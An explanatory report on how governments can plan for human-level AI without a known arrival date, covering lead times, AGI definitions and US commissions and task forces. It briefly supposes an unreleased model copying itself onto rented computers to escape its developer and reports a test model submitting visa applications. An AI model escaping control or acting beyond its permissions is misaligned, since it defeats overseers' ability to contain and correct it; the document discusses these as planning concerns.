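# How governments can plan for human-level AI when no one knows when it will arrive

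## Why governments must plan without an arrival date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary in how capable a system must be, and experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The date matters to governments because AGI could change employment, security, schooling and electricity demand, and because the measures they might want in place by then often take years to set up. A measure's lead time is the time between deciding on it and having it work.

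Officials plan most long projects by fixing a completion date and counting back to when work must start. They cannot do this for AGI because nobody knows when it will arrive, yet some of the work would have to start many years before it does.

### Decisions that depend on the date

Safety laws can take effect fairly quickly once a legislature has agreed on a text. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists three laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California enacted SB-53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and applies from January 2027. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the reporting duty was originally due to begin in August 2026. These delays range from a few months to a little over two years, not counting the drafting and bargaining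 that came before.

Testing capacity means the staff, equipment and access a government needs to find out what a new AI model can do. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that security testing has to happen before a developer releases a model. Governments therefore need testers in place before the release. It is hard to say how long building this capacity typically takes, because the first public institutes for this work are only a few years old.

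The time needed to prepare unemployment insurance is better documented. The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes for Congress, looked at eight states that had replaced or were replacing their benefit computer systems. Its report, *Unemployment Insurance*, found that the two finished projects, in Maine and Pennsylvania, took about six years each, and the unfinished ones were planned to take two to seven years. Sarma and colleagues point out that securing money for higher benefits and adding places on retraining courses also take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass redundancies will have little to offer the first people who lose their jobs.

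Changing a school curriculum takes years. England's curriculum review reported in November 2025. In the UK government's *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, ministers aim to publish the final text by spring 2027, for first teaching from September 2028. The Key's *National Curriculum for 2028*, a guide for school governors, gives the same start date and lists a consultation that closes on 7 February 2027. The new curriculum will therefore reach classrooms nearly three years after the review, and a five-year-old who starts under it will turn 18 in about 2041. Its writers cannot avoid making assumptions about work in the 2040s.

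Power supply matters both before and after AGI arrives, because developers need electricity to train and run AI systems in data centres. According to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Electricity 2026* (2026), a data centre takes one to three years to build, while new grid infrastructure takes five to fifteen years to plan, permit and complete. New high-voltage lines take seven years or more. An IEA survey of manufacturers and others in the industry also found waits of up to four years for large power transformers.

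Defence procurement is the slowest of the six. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major US programmes take over twelve years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects that average to rise. At that pace, a weapon system the Pentagon starts in 2026 would enter service around 2038.

How much this planning matters depends on when human-level AI is expected, and forecasts differ widely. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some heads of leading AI laboratories expected it between 2026 and 2029, while the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

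A government can subtract its lead times from an early and a late arrival date to find the last year it could decide and still be ready in each case.

| Decision | Approximate lead time | Last year to decide, if AGI arrives in 2029 | Last year to decide, if AGI arrives in 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety law, from adoption to application | A few months to 2 years | 2027 or 2028 | 2045 or 2046 |
| School curriculum, from review to first teaching | 3 years | 2026 | 2044 |
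| Unemployment insurance system | 6 years | 2023 | 2041 |
| New high-voltage power line | 7 years or more | 2022 or earlier | 2040 or earlier |
| Major weapon system | 12 years or more | 2017 or earlier | 2035 or earlier |

If the early date is right, three of these five deadlines have already passed, but if the later one is right, a minister could put off all five decisions for another nine years. These deadlines are rough, because late policies can still help and some lead times can be shortened under pressure. A benefits system that arrives two years late still helps people who lose their jobs in the third year. Grid operators can install equipment that adjusts a power line's limit to the weather, which the IEA says adds 20 to 30 percent to capacity within one or two years. Shortcuts sometimes fail, though. The Pentagon's rapid acquisition route is meant to take five years, but GAO found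 that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and some are ending without producing anything troops can use.

The table also understates how long governments need, because it mostly counts from the decision. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has studied delay in curriculum reform and separates the time it takes to recognise a need for change, agree on a plan and carry it out. If a government notices the need late and then argues for two years, the lead time doesn't include those two years.

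Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against assuming an early arrival and starting everything now. Preparing too late could mean dangerous systems in use without safeguards. If a country prepares too early, it can still use the trained staff and testing laboratories. But early regulation can burden small firms more than large ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempt as a result. Spending on a speculative future also takes money from present problems. If taken far enough, the argument that a catastrophe would be worse than the expense of any precaution would justify almost any level of spending.

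### Risk and deep uncertainty

Planners distinguish *risk* from *deep uncertainty*. Under risk, people can list the possible outcomes and have good grounds for assigning a probability to each. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model to use, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

If a town's river has a long record of floods, engineers may agree that a severe flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. If the flood would do £400 million of damage, the average yearly loss is £4 million. On those figures, a wall that prevents the damage is worth building at £3 million a year but not at £6 million. This is a case of risk because the council has a sound method for deciding, even if the flood comes next spring, before the wall is built.

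The arrival of AGI meets all three conditions in the definition of deep uncertainty. Experts disagree about the right model of AI progress, since some think larger versions of present methods will be enough and others think AGI needs new ideas. They also disagree about the probabilities, and Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a survey frames its question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. People who accept the same forecast may still value the outcomes differently, as when a government official worries more about security and a venture capitalist more about lost innovation.

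A planner could still get a single date by averaging the estimates. Giving equal weight to 2029 and 2047 produces a mean of 2038. But a government that has everything ready for 2038 will be nine years late if human-level AI arrives in 2029 and nine years early if it arrives in 2047. Averaging also hides the disagreement between the estimates, which the government most needed to know about.

Governments still have some evidence to plan with, even though the arrival date is deeply uncertain. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as fairly robust signals of where AI is heading, and predictions of a particular year as weak ones. Officials can use the trends without relying on a predicted date.

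### Two ways to plan

Mengesha and colleagues contrast two styles of planning, which they call "predict-then-act" and "monitor-and-adapt".

Under the predict-then-act method, officials list the threats, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, rank them and prepare for those at the top. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register and the security assessment that underlies it both work this way. The method's merits are that it directs limited money to a short list and lets a parliament ask why one threat outranks another. It is plainly the right choice for the river.

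The UK assessment's cutoffs make it poorly suited to AGI. Mengesha and colleagues note that it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, along with anything that officials rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Most of the lead times in the table are longer than two years, so by the time an AI threat came close enough to enter the ranking, it would be too late to build a power line or replace a benefits system in response.

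A high rank does not guarantee the right preparation either. Pandemic influenza topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on, and the influenza plans had not allowed for that. This is one case, and critics of the method picked it, but it shows that officials can correctly rank a pandemic as a top risk and still prepare for the wrong one.

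Officials who monitor and adapt start with a range of possible futures and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each. They put in place measures that would be useful in many of those futures, buy cheap protection against the worst, watch for signs of which future is arriving, and change the plan when the signs change. Mengesha and colleagues trace the approach to work in the early and mid-2000s and list American defence planning and Dutch flood protection among its uses.

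One example is an unreleased AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control and onto rented computers. Nobody can give a reliable probability for this, but officials can still work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would have to make the computers' owner switch them off. If any of these is missing, they have found a gap worth closing no matter when human-level AI arrives.

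In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of a planned 65 government capabilities against scenarios of this kind. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every prioritisation rule they tried. Each capability received at most two ratings, so the result does little more than illustrate the method, and the researchers themselves say the ranking is tentative.

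The approach can go wrong in several ways. Planners must choose which futures to consider, and their choice can bias the whole plan. Of the 15 scenarios that US emergency planners used in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism. The planners kept using those scenarios long after the threats had changed, so they had in effect stopped monitoring. A wide set of futures also produces more useful measures than any government will fund, and planners need other methods to choose among them. They also need a way to decide when to spend the money, which a list of measures does not provide.

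A government can use both styles of planning. The UK has supplemented its ranked register with a National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. Planners using the second style still monitor forecasts, among other things.

### What a minister receives

Four tools recur in this work, and people often confuse them. The easiest way to tell them apart is to compare what a minister responsible for unemployment insurance would receive from each.

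A *horizon scan* is a systematic, repeated search for early signs of change that may matter to policy, and it produces a list of things to look into. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), written for British civil servants, describes it as looking beyond the current parliamentary term for weak signals, which look like background noise until someone connects them. A minister might read in a scan that several large accountancy firms have stopped hiring trainees, but the scan would not establish that AI is the cause or that the pattern will spread.

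A *forecast* gives the probability that an event will happen by a given date, precisely enough for someone to score it later. For example, it might give a 15 percent chance that new claims from office workers will double by the end of 2029. The minister can use this to judge urgency, but she can't learn from it what to do, and she may not learn whether anything she does would change the probability.

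A *scenario* describes one possible future in coherent detail so that a government can test its plans against it. Unlike a forecast, it carries no probability, so a minister who objects that it is unlikely has misunderstood its purpose. The minister's officials might write an account of a year in which firms automate office work faster than new jobs appear, and then check whether the claims system would cope, where the money would come from and which office would run out of staff first. The Government Office for Science suggests building several scenarios from two major uncertainties, so that officials test a policy against more than one future.

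A *trigger* is the level of an indicator, a quantity officials track over time, at which a review or action the government has agreed in advance begins. For example, if claims from office workers rise by 30 percent (an invented figure) over two quarters, the department starts hiring extra staff and brings a prepared bill to parliament. Choosing a good level is hard. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such levels as automatic trip wires, since AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

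### The planning cycle

The tools depend on one another, which gives the work a natural order.

1. Decide what would count as human-level breadth, so that everyone is watching for the same thing.
2. Give the task to somebody. A commission or task force can study the question and report, while a permanent office for science advice, foresight or testing can keep watching after the report is out.
3. Scan for signs that AI systems are becoming able to do more kinds of thinking.
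4. Collect judgements from experts and forecasters about what may happen and when.
5. Extrapolate from measurements of AI systems, as a check on those judgements.
6. Build scenarios from the results and rehearse them with the people who would have to respond.
7. Choose policies that hold up across early, late and very late arrival dates.
8. Set triggers for the measures that can wait, early enough to leave room for their lead times.

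After that, a government has to decide what it can reasonably begin now with the staff and money it has. Then it repeats the work from the scan, and sometimes from the definition, because AI systems will have changed.

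## Deciding what would count as human-level breadth

A planning body needs a written definition of AGI before it starts watching for it, because experts who look at the same AI systems disagree about whether AGI is already here. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, a small sample that gives only rough percentages. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll, says that 22.3 percent think AGI already exists and 3.9 percent think nobody can ever build it. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Each researcher had to decide how wide a "wide range" is, so a minister who asked them whether AGI had arrived would in effect be asking each one a different question.

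The definition of AGI also affects policy advice. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 war games in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

Governments need to define cognitive breadth in particular, meaning how many kinds of thinking a system can do at human level, as opposed to how well it does any one of them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the AI developer Anthropic, found that 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own job by then. These answers are compatible because a discovery can come from extraordinary skill in one field, while most jobs mix several kinds of thinking, and an AI that lacks one of them can leave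 much of the work to a person.

### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter, the company's founding statement of aims, sets the bar at "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues use much the same definition. This definition points officials to jobs and output, which they already measure, but it doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". The bar can also move, because work that AI makes very cheap may no longer be among the most valuable.

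AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses two targets. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other target, *full automation of labour*, comes when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. For both, they told respondents to consider whether the technology could do the work and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. They also set aside work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

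Officials should check the definition even when the term is familiar. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but for AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. That is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

*Levels of AGI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median adult in that group, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The paper rates generality and autonomy separately. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, define five levels in each of nine areas, including language, social interaction and the handling of physical objects. Scales like these let officials record progress that falls short of AGI.

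Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results, and take ten domains from it:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems
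- working memory
- long-term memory storage, which means learning new things and keeping them
- long-term memory retrieval, which includes not making things up
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. The researchers scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) at 57 percent. They compare AI with one educated person, not a whole workforce, and warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

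The choice of domains matters as much as the scoring. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities in the parent theory, which includes touch and smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score that draws on the same theory but gives physical ability half the weight:

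generality = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A system with full marks for every kind of reasoning and none for movement would get 0.5. Its inability to move would not lower its score on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. A ministry planning for social care would need to take movement into account, though one concerned with office work might reasonably ignore it.

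The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

1. "AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks."
2. "AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain domains."
3. AI "outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

The document's glossary defines AGI as "human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks", so the middle trajectory would already qualify. An annex describes the same trajectory as matching "an average human", which is a lower standard than matching most people at a task.

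### How much the definition moves the date

The AI Impacts surveys give the clearest measure of this, because researchers in the same survey gave dates for both targets. Each date in the table is the year by which their combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance that the target will have been reached.

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
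| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 date for occupations as 122 years from the survey. AI Impacts published the 2024 answers only in September 2026, and the figures here come from a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Those figures put the date for every task five years earlier than the 2047 that planners have been quoting.

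Based on the 2023 figures, a government that needs seven years to build a power line could wait until 2040 to start under one definition of human-level AI and until 2109 under the other.

The gap is hard to justify logically. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the difference but offer several possible reasons. Respondents had to give dates for four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, before they were asked about all occupations, and thinking through concrete cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

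Both survey questions were about feasibility, but some respondents may have predicted when AI would be adopted, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment.

The 69-year gap probably reflects the phrasing of the questions as well as real differences between automating tasks and automating occupations, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. So the gap does not measure how much harder occupations are to automate than tasks. An official who quotes either date should also quote the question that produced it.

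### Mean, minimum and count

Once a body has chosen its domains, it still has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a system is tested in ten domains, where 100 means human level. It scores 100 in seven, 60 in two and 0 in one. Its mean is (7 × 100 + 2 × 60 + 0) ÷ 10 = 82. Its lowest score is 0, and it is at human level in seven domains out of ten.

The table compares this system, A, with an improved version of itself and with a system, B, that has the same mean.

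| System | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Domains at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 in seven domains, 60 in two, 0 in one | 82 | 0 | 7 |
| A, improved | 100 in nine domains, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 82 in all ten domains | 82 | 82 | 0 |

The mean helps a government judge how fast AI is improving overall, and so how often to review its plans, but it is a poor guide to what a system can do on its own. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a total lack of ability in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of an AI that scores 90 percent for speed and 0 percent for long-term memory storage. It still earns nine points towards AGI for its speed, although it cannot retain anything new from one session to the next.

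The lowest score shows whether a system could take over from a person without someone covering for a missing ability. If system A's zero is in memory storage, it might answer each letter to a benefits office well but remember nothing of last week's decision about the same claimant. A member of staff would have to keep the history and supply it each time. Improving A in two other domains raises its mean to 90, but the office would still need that person.

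Departments can use the count to see how many kinds of thinking AI can already do at human level, and so where to look for early effects on work and training. But the count excludes domains where a system falls just short of human level, so System B scores zero although it may be useful in every domain.

GPT-5's published scores show the same problem. It scored 57 percent overall and zero in its lowest domain, memory storage. It earned full marks in only two domains: mathematics, and reading and writing. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these figures don't show how well the best current systems perform. The weakness in memory has persisted, though. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science reported that many systems now have memory functions but still lack a natural way to keep learning from experience.

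### Capability, deployment and social change

Even people who agree on a definition may be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. A *capability* exists when some system can first do the work, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include that capability. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

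The gaps between these events can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first firms adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the factories took so long because they had to reorganise work around the new technology, and software can gain users before that happens.

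*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and cites Anthropic's estimate that over 90 percent of its AI research and development work is at the level called "AI collaborates" or above. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a stricter measure, the share of work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Both sets of figures are the company's estimates of its own work, and they measure how much it hands over to AI, which depends on trust and cost as well as ability.

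Economists expect the wider economy to change more slowly. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on a study that asked 69 economists about several rates of AI progress. In the fastest case, AI could complete years of research in days by 2030. Even then, they expected the share of working-age Americans in the labour force to fall only from about 61.9 to 59.3 percent by that year. That would be a serious loss of work, but far smaller than such a large gain in capability might suggest.

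Each event matters to different departments. Security officials need to know when a capability first exists, because a dangerous system can do harm before it goes on sale. Regulators of medical or financial products can track deployment instead. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour and education policy can follow economic change, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. That advice suits measures a government can introduce quickly, such as a temporary rise in benefits, but not a benefits computer system that takes six years to replace, unless the gap between deployment and job losses is at least that long.

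### Does "arrival" mean anything?

Some experts think AGI is too incoherent a concept, or too distant, to deserve sustained attention from policymakers at present. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports this view in its account of a policy meeting at the US Capitol.

The argument that "human-level AI" is an incoherent concept starts from how unevenly AI improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, yet GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. If AI passes people in one domain this year and in another five years later, no single day clearly marks when it reached human level, and any day an official picks will depend on which abilities the official tested. The choice may not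 matter much, because a system could be dangerous in one field while still weak in others. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the AGI threshold, since it has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it.

Defenders of the concept can answer that a definition covering all tasks stays coherent however uneven the progress is, because either people still do better at some task or they don't. Unevenness only delays the date until AI catches up in its weakest domain. System A does not yet meet this definition, and its scores show which ability is missing.

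Nobody can test every task, so any real assessment of breadth has to rely on a sample. A standard that requires human-level performance in every domain may also be met too late to be useful, because a system at human level in nine domains could disrupt employment for years before it reached the tenth.

Governments can deal with the second problem by tracking several dimensions and tying each policy to the ones that matter for it. Participants at the Capitol meeting favoured thresholds for particular capabilities, such as automating research and development or working autonomously for long periods. A security agency could act when AI crossed one of these thresholds, even if the overall definition remained unmet. The objection is therefore a good reason not to tie every policy to a single arrival date. It is a weaker reason to give up defining the end point, because forecasters need a definition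 to check their forecasts against later.

### A specification a planning body could use

A working definition should settle in advance the points that people would otherwise dispute after seeing the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the ten-domain definition with fixing its domains beforehand, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones in which a system does badly. It also points out that this definition does not state whether a system may depend on a person's prompts.

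The numbers below are illustrative, and a government would need to test them before adopting them.

| Item | Example wording | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, with physical skills as a separate score | Officials can see which abilities they are leaving out |
| Comparison group | The median result of university graduates on the same tasks | "Human level" could otherwise mean an average person or a leading expert |
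| Reliability | The system matches that result on at least 95 of every 100 new tasks in each domain | One impressive demonstration does not show that a system is dependable |
| Help allowed | A person sets the task and then gives no further help | Hidden human work could make a system look more capable than it is |
| Cost limit | Running the system and checking its work costs no more than paying a graduate to do the task | A developer could otherwise pass at a price no employer would pay |
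| Judge | A public testing body with no financial stake in the result, which publishes every domain score | Developers may gain from an early declaration or a late one |

The same system must meet the standard in all ten domains. Otherwise, ten specialist programs could pass by covering one domain each, even though none of them is general.

Reliability needs particular care because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A department that wants AI to handle whole cases should therefore test it on whole cases, or set a much higher standard for each step.

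The body should publish the mean, the lowest score and the count alongside its overall verdict. It should also record separately when a capability first appeared, when organisations began using it and when it began to affect the wider economy. If the body later changes the definition, for example by comparing AI with experts instead of graduates, it should keep publishing results under the old definition for several years so that forecasters who answered the original question can find out whether they were right.

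## Commissions, committees and task forces

Once a government has a written definition of AGI, somebody has to apply it. The government can give this work to a commission, committee or task force, appointing people who mostly have other jobs to study a question and report. This is quicker than building a permanent office, and it can bring in experts whom a ministry could not hire. But most of these bodies stop monitoring once they have reported, and many have no right to see the evidence they need.

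### Commissions of outside experts

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security. Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business. They knew the technology well, but their employers sold computing services to the government. A privacy group sued for access to the commission's records and meetings, and won in federal court.

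The commission sent Congress its recommendations in batches, so Congress was able to include some of them in the defence act for fiscal 2021, before the final report came out in March 2021. This was sensible because Congress passes that act once a year, and advice that misses it may have to wait for the next one.

The commission closed in October 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody had a duty to revise its report, which ran to more than 700 pages. Schmidt set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which could continue the research but had no official mandate.

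The National AI Commission Act, a 2023 bill, would have created a commission of twenty members, half chosen by each party. They would have published an interim report after six months, a final report six months later and a follow-up a year after that. For the follow-up, the same members would have had to check their advice against another year of AI progress. The bill never became law.

A standing commission has a continuing mandate, so it can correct itself for as long as Congress funds it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has advised Congress since 2000. The party leaders in each chamber appoint its twelve members for two-year terms, and each year it holds hearings and publishes a report. In November 2024 its leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

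The commission worried that China might build AGI first, and a government that waited for proof of China's intentions could get it too late. But the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report gave little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. Schmidt himself, writing with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), warned that such a project could provoke China into sabotage or other countermeasures.

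The commission's mandate probably influenced its advice. Congress asked it to study how the relationship with China affects American security, so it was likely to treat AGI as a contest with China. A commission on employment might have studied the same AI systems and recommended a better benefits system. Long experience with trade and military questions also doesn't qualify a commission to judge how close AGI is.

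### A committee of officials set by statute

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the U.S. Congress assigned this planning to the Pentagon's own leaders. The section is part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets American defence policy. It required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, about fifteen weeks after the act became law on 18 December 2025.

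Congress listed the committee's members by office. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the heads of acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller (who oversees the budget), and the chief AI officer. A committee like this can move money and people, which matters when a weapon system takes twelve years to deliver. But its members are busy, and none has the job of telling the department that it is wrong. The Secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers", which can bring in companies and universities, but he decides which ones.

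The committee has six duties. It must write a policy for adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must analyse where AI is heading, including new kinds of model, chips and infrastructure, and assess what America's adversaries might do with AI. It must also work out how advanced AI would affect military commanders. Finally, it must produce a strategy for adopting AI that covers safeguards, resources and measurable goals, and develop options for defending against hostile use of AI.

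Congress asked for forecasts over several periods but let the committee decide how long each should be.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. If the Pentagon set it up on the last permitted day, it would need to meet at least three times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The Deputy Secretary sends the report to the defence committees of Congress and must publish the unclassified part, though he may add a classified annex. The committee's authority lasts until 31 December 2027, so its members must keep meeting for eleven months after the report is due, but they have no duty to tell Congress what they learn in that time.

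The idea began as a separate bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. Congress kept the bill's dates and nearly all of its membership list but changed much of the rest.

| Clause | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
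| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Trajectory to study | The current one | The forecast one, over several periods |
| Human control | Ethical and policy safeguards | Technical safeguards as well, and an assessment of people's ability to override AI |
| Funding | New methods such as loans and purchase commitments | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
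| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Set up by | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Report by | 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| Ends | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The wider subject is an improvement because it covers dangerous systems that fall short of AGI. Dropping the definition is harder to defend because the enacted text still uses the term. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, a news report published shortly before the text passed, used IBM's description of AGI, in which AI matches people "across any task". Rounds's bill had required this only for most cognitive tasks. The committee could choose either standard, or avoid choosing, and Congress might not notice until it read the report.

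Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee is doing its work, because Section 1535 does not require the Pentagon to announce meetings, publish minutes or confirm that the committee exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) came out six days after the April deadline and describes the committee only as something the Secretary has to create. It also lists two related bodies, a team that will write standards for assessing AI models and a task force that will build isolated computing environments for experiments. Both could supply the committee with evidence, but Section 1535 does not require them to.

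Some legislators want part of this work to continue without an end date. An amendment proposed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would create a Pentagon cell to "continuously monitor, assess, and report on" progress towards AGI by China and other adversaries. The cell would watch foreign programmes, so another body would still have to track American companies.

### A presidential task force

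The date of the Pentagon's report falls eighteen months after Rounds introduced his bill. A president can move much faster. On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, CNN (2026) reported. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the task force does not deal only with systems that surpass people.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its three vice chairs are:

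- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition
- Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. Michael's post also entitles him to a seat on the Section 1535 committee, so he could share each group's findings with the other.

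The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this began a 120-day period, which runs to about 12 February 2027. Press accounts of the charter say that the task force must send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. They also list threats to banking, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply.

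At the first meeting, the members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* adds that Sacks will lead a risk study and that the task force set up three committees. Michael's committee will handle incident reports from AI companies, Kupor's will handle critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's will handle law enforcement. The Department of Labor will receive findings on jobs and the economy.

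NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* noted that the White House's account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The charter reportedly raises one possible law, which would require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. For now the task force relies on warnings and existing law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification. It describes the task force's first case as an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

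The Justice Department has since formed its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the department announced it on 5 November to coordinate its AI investigations and deal with Clayton's group.

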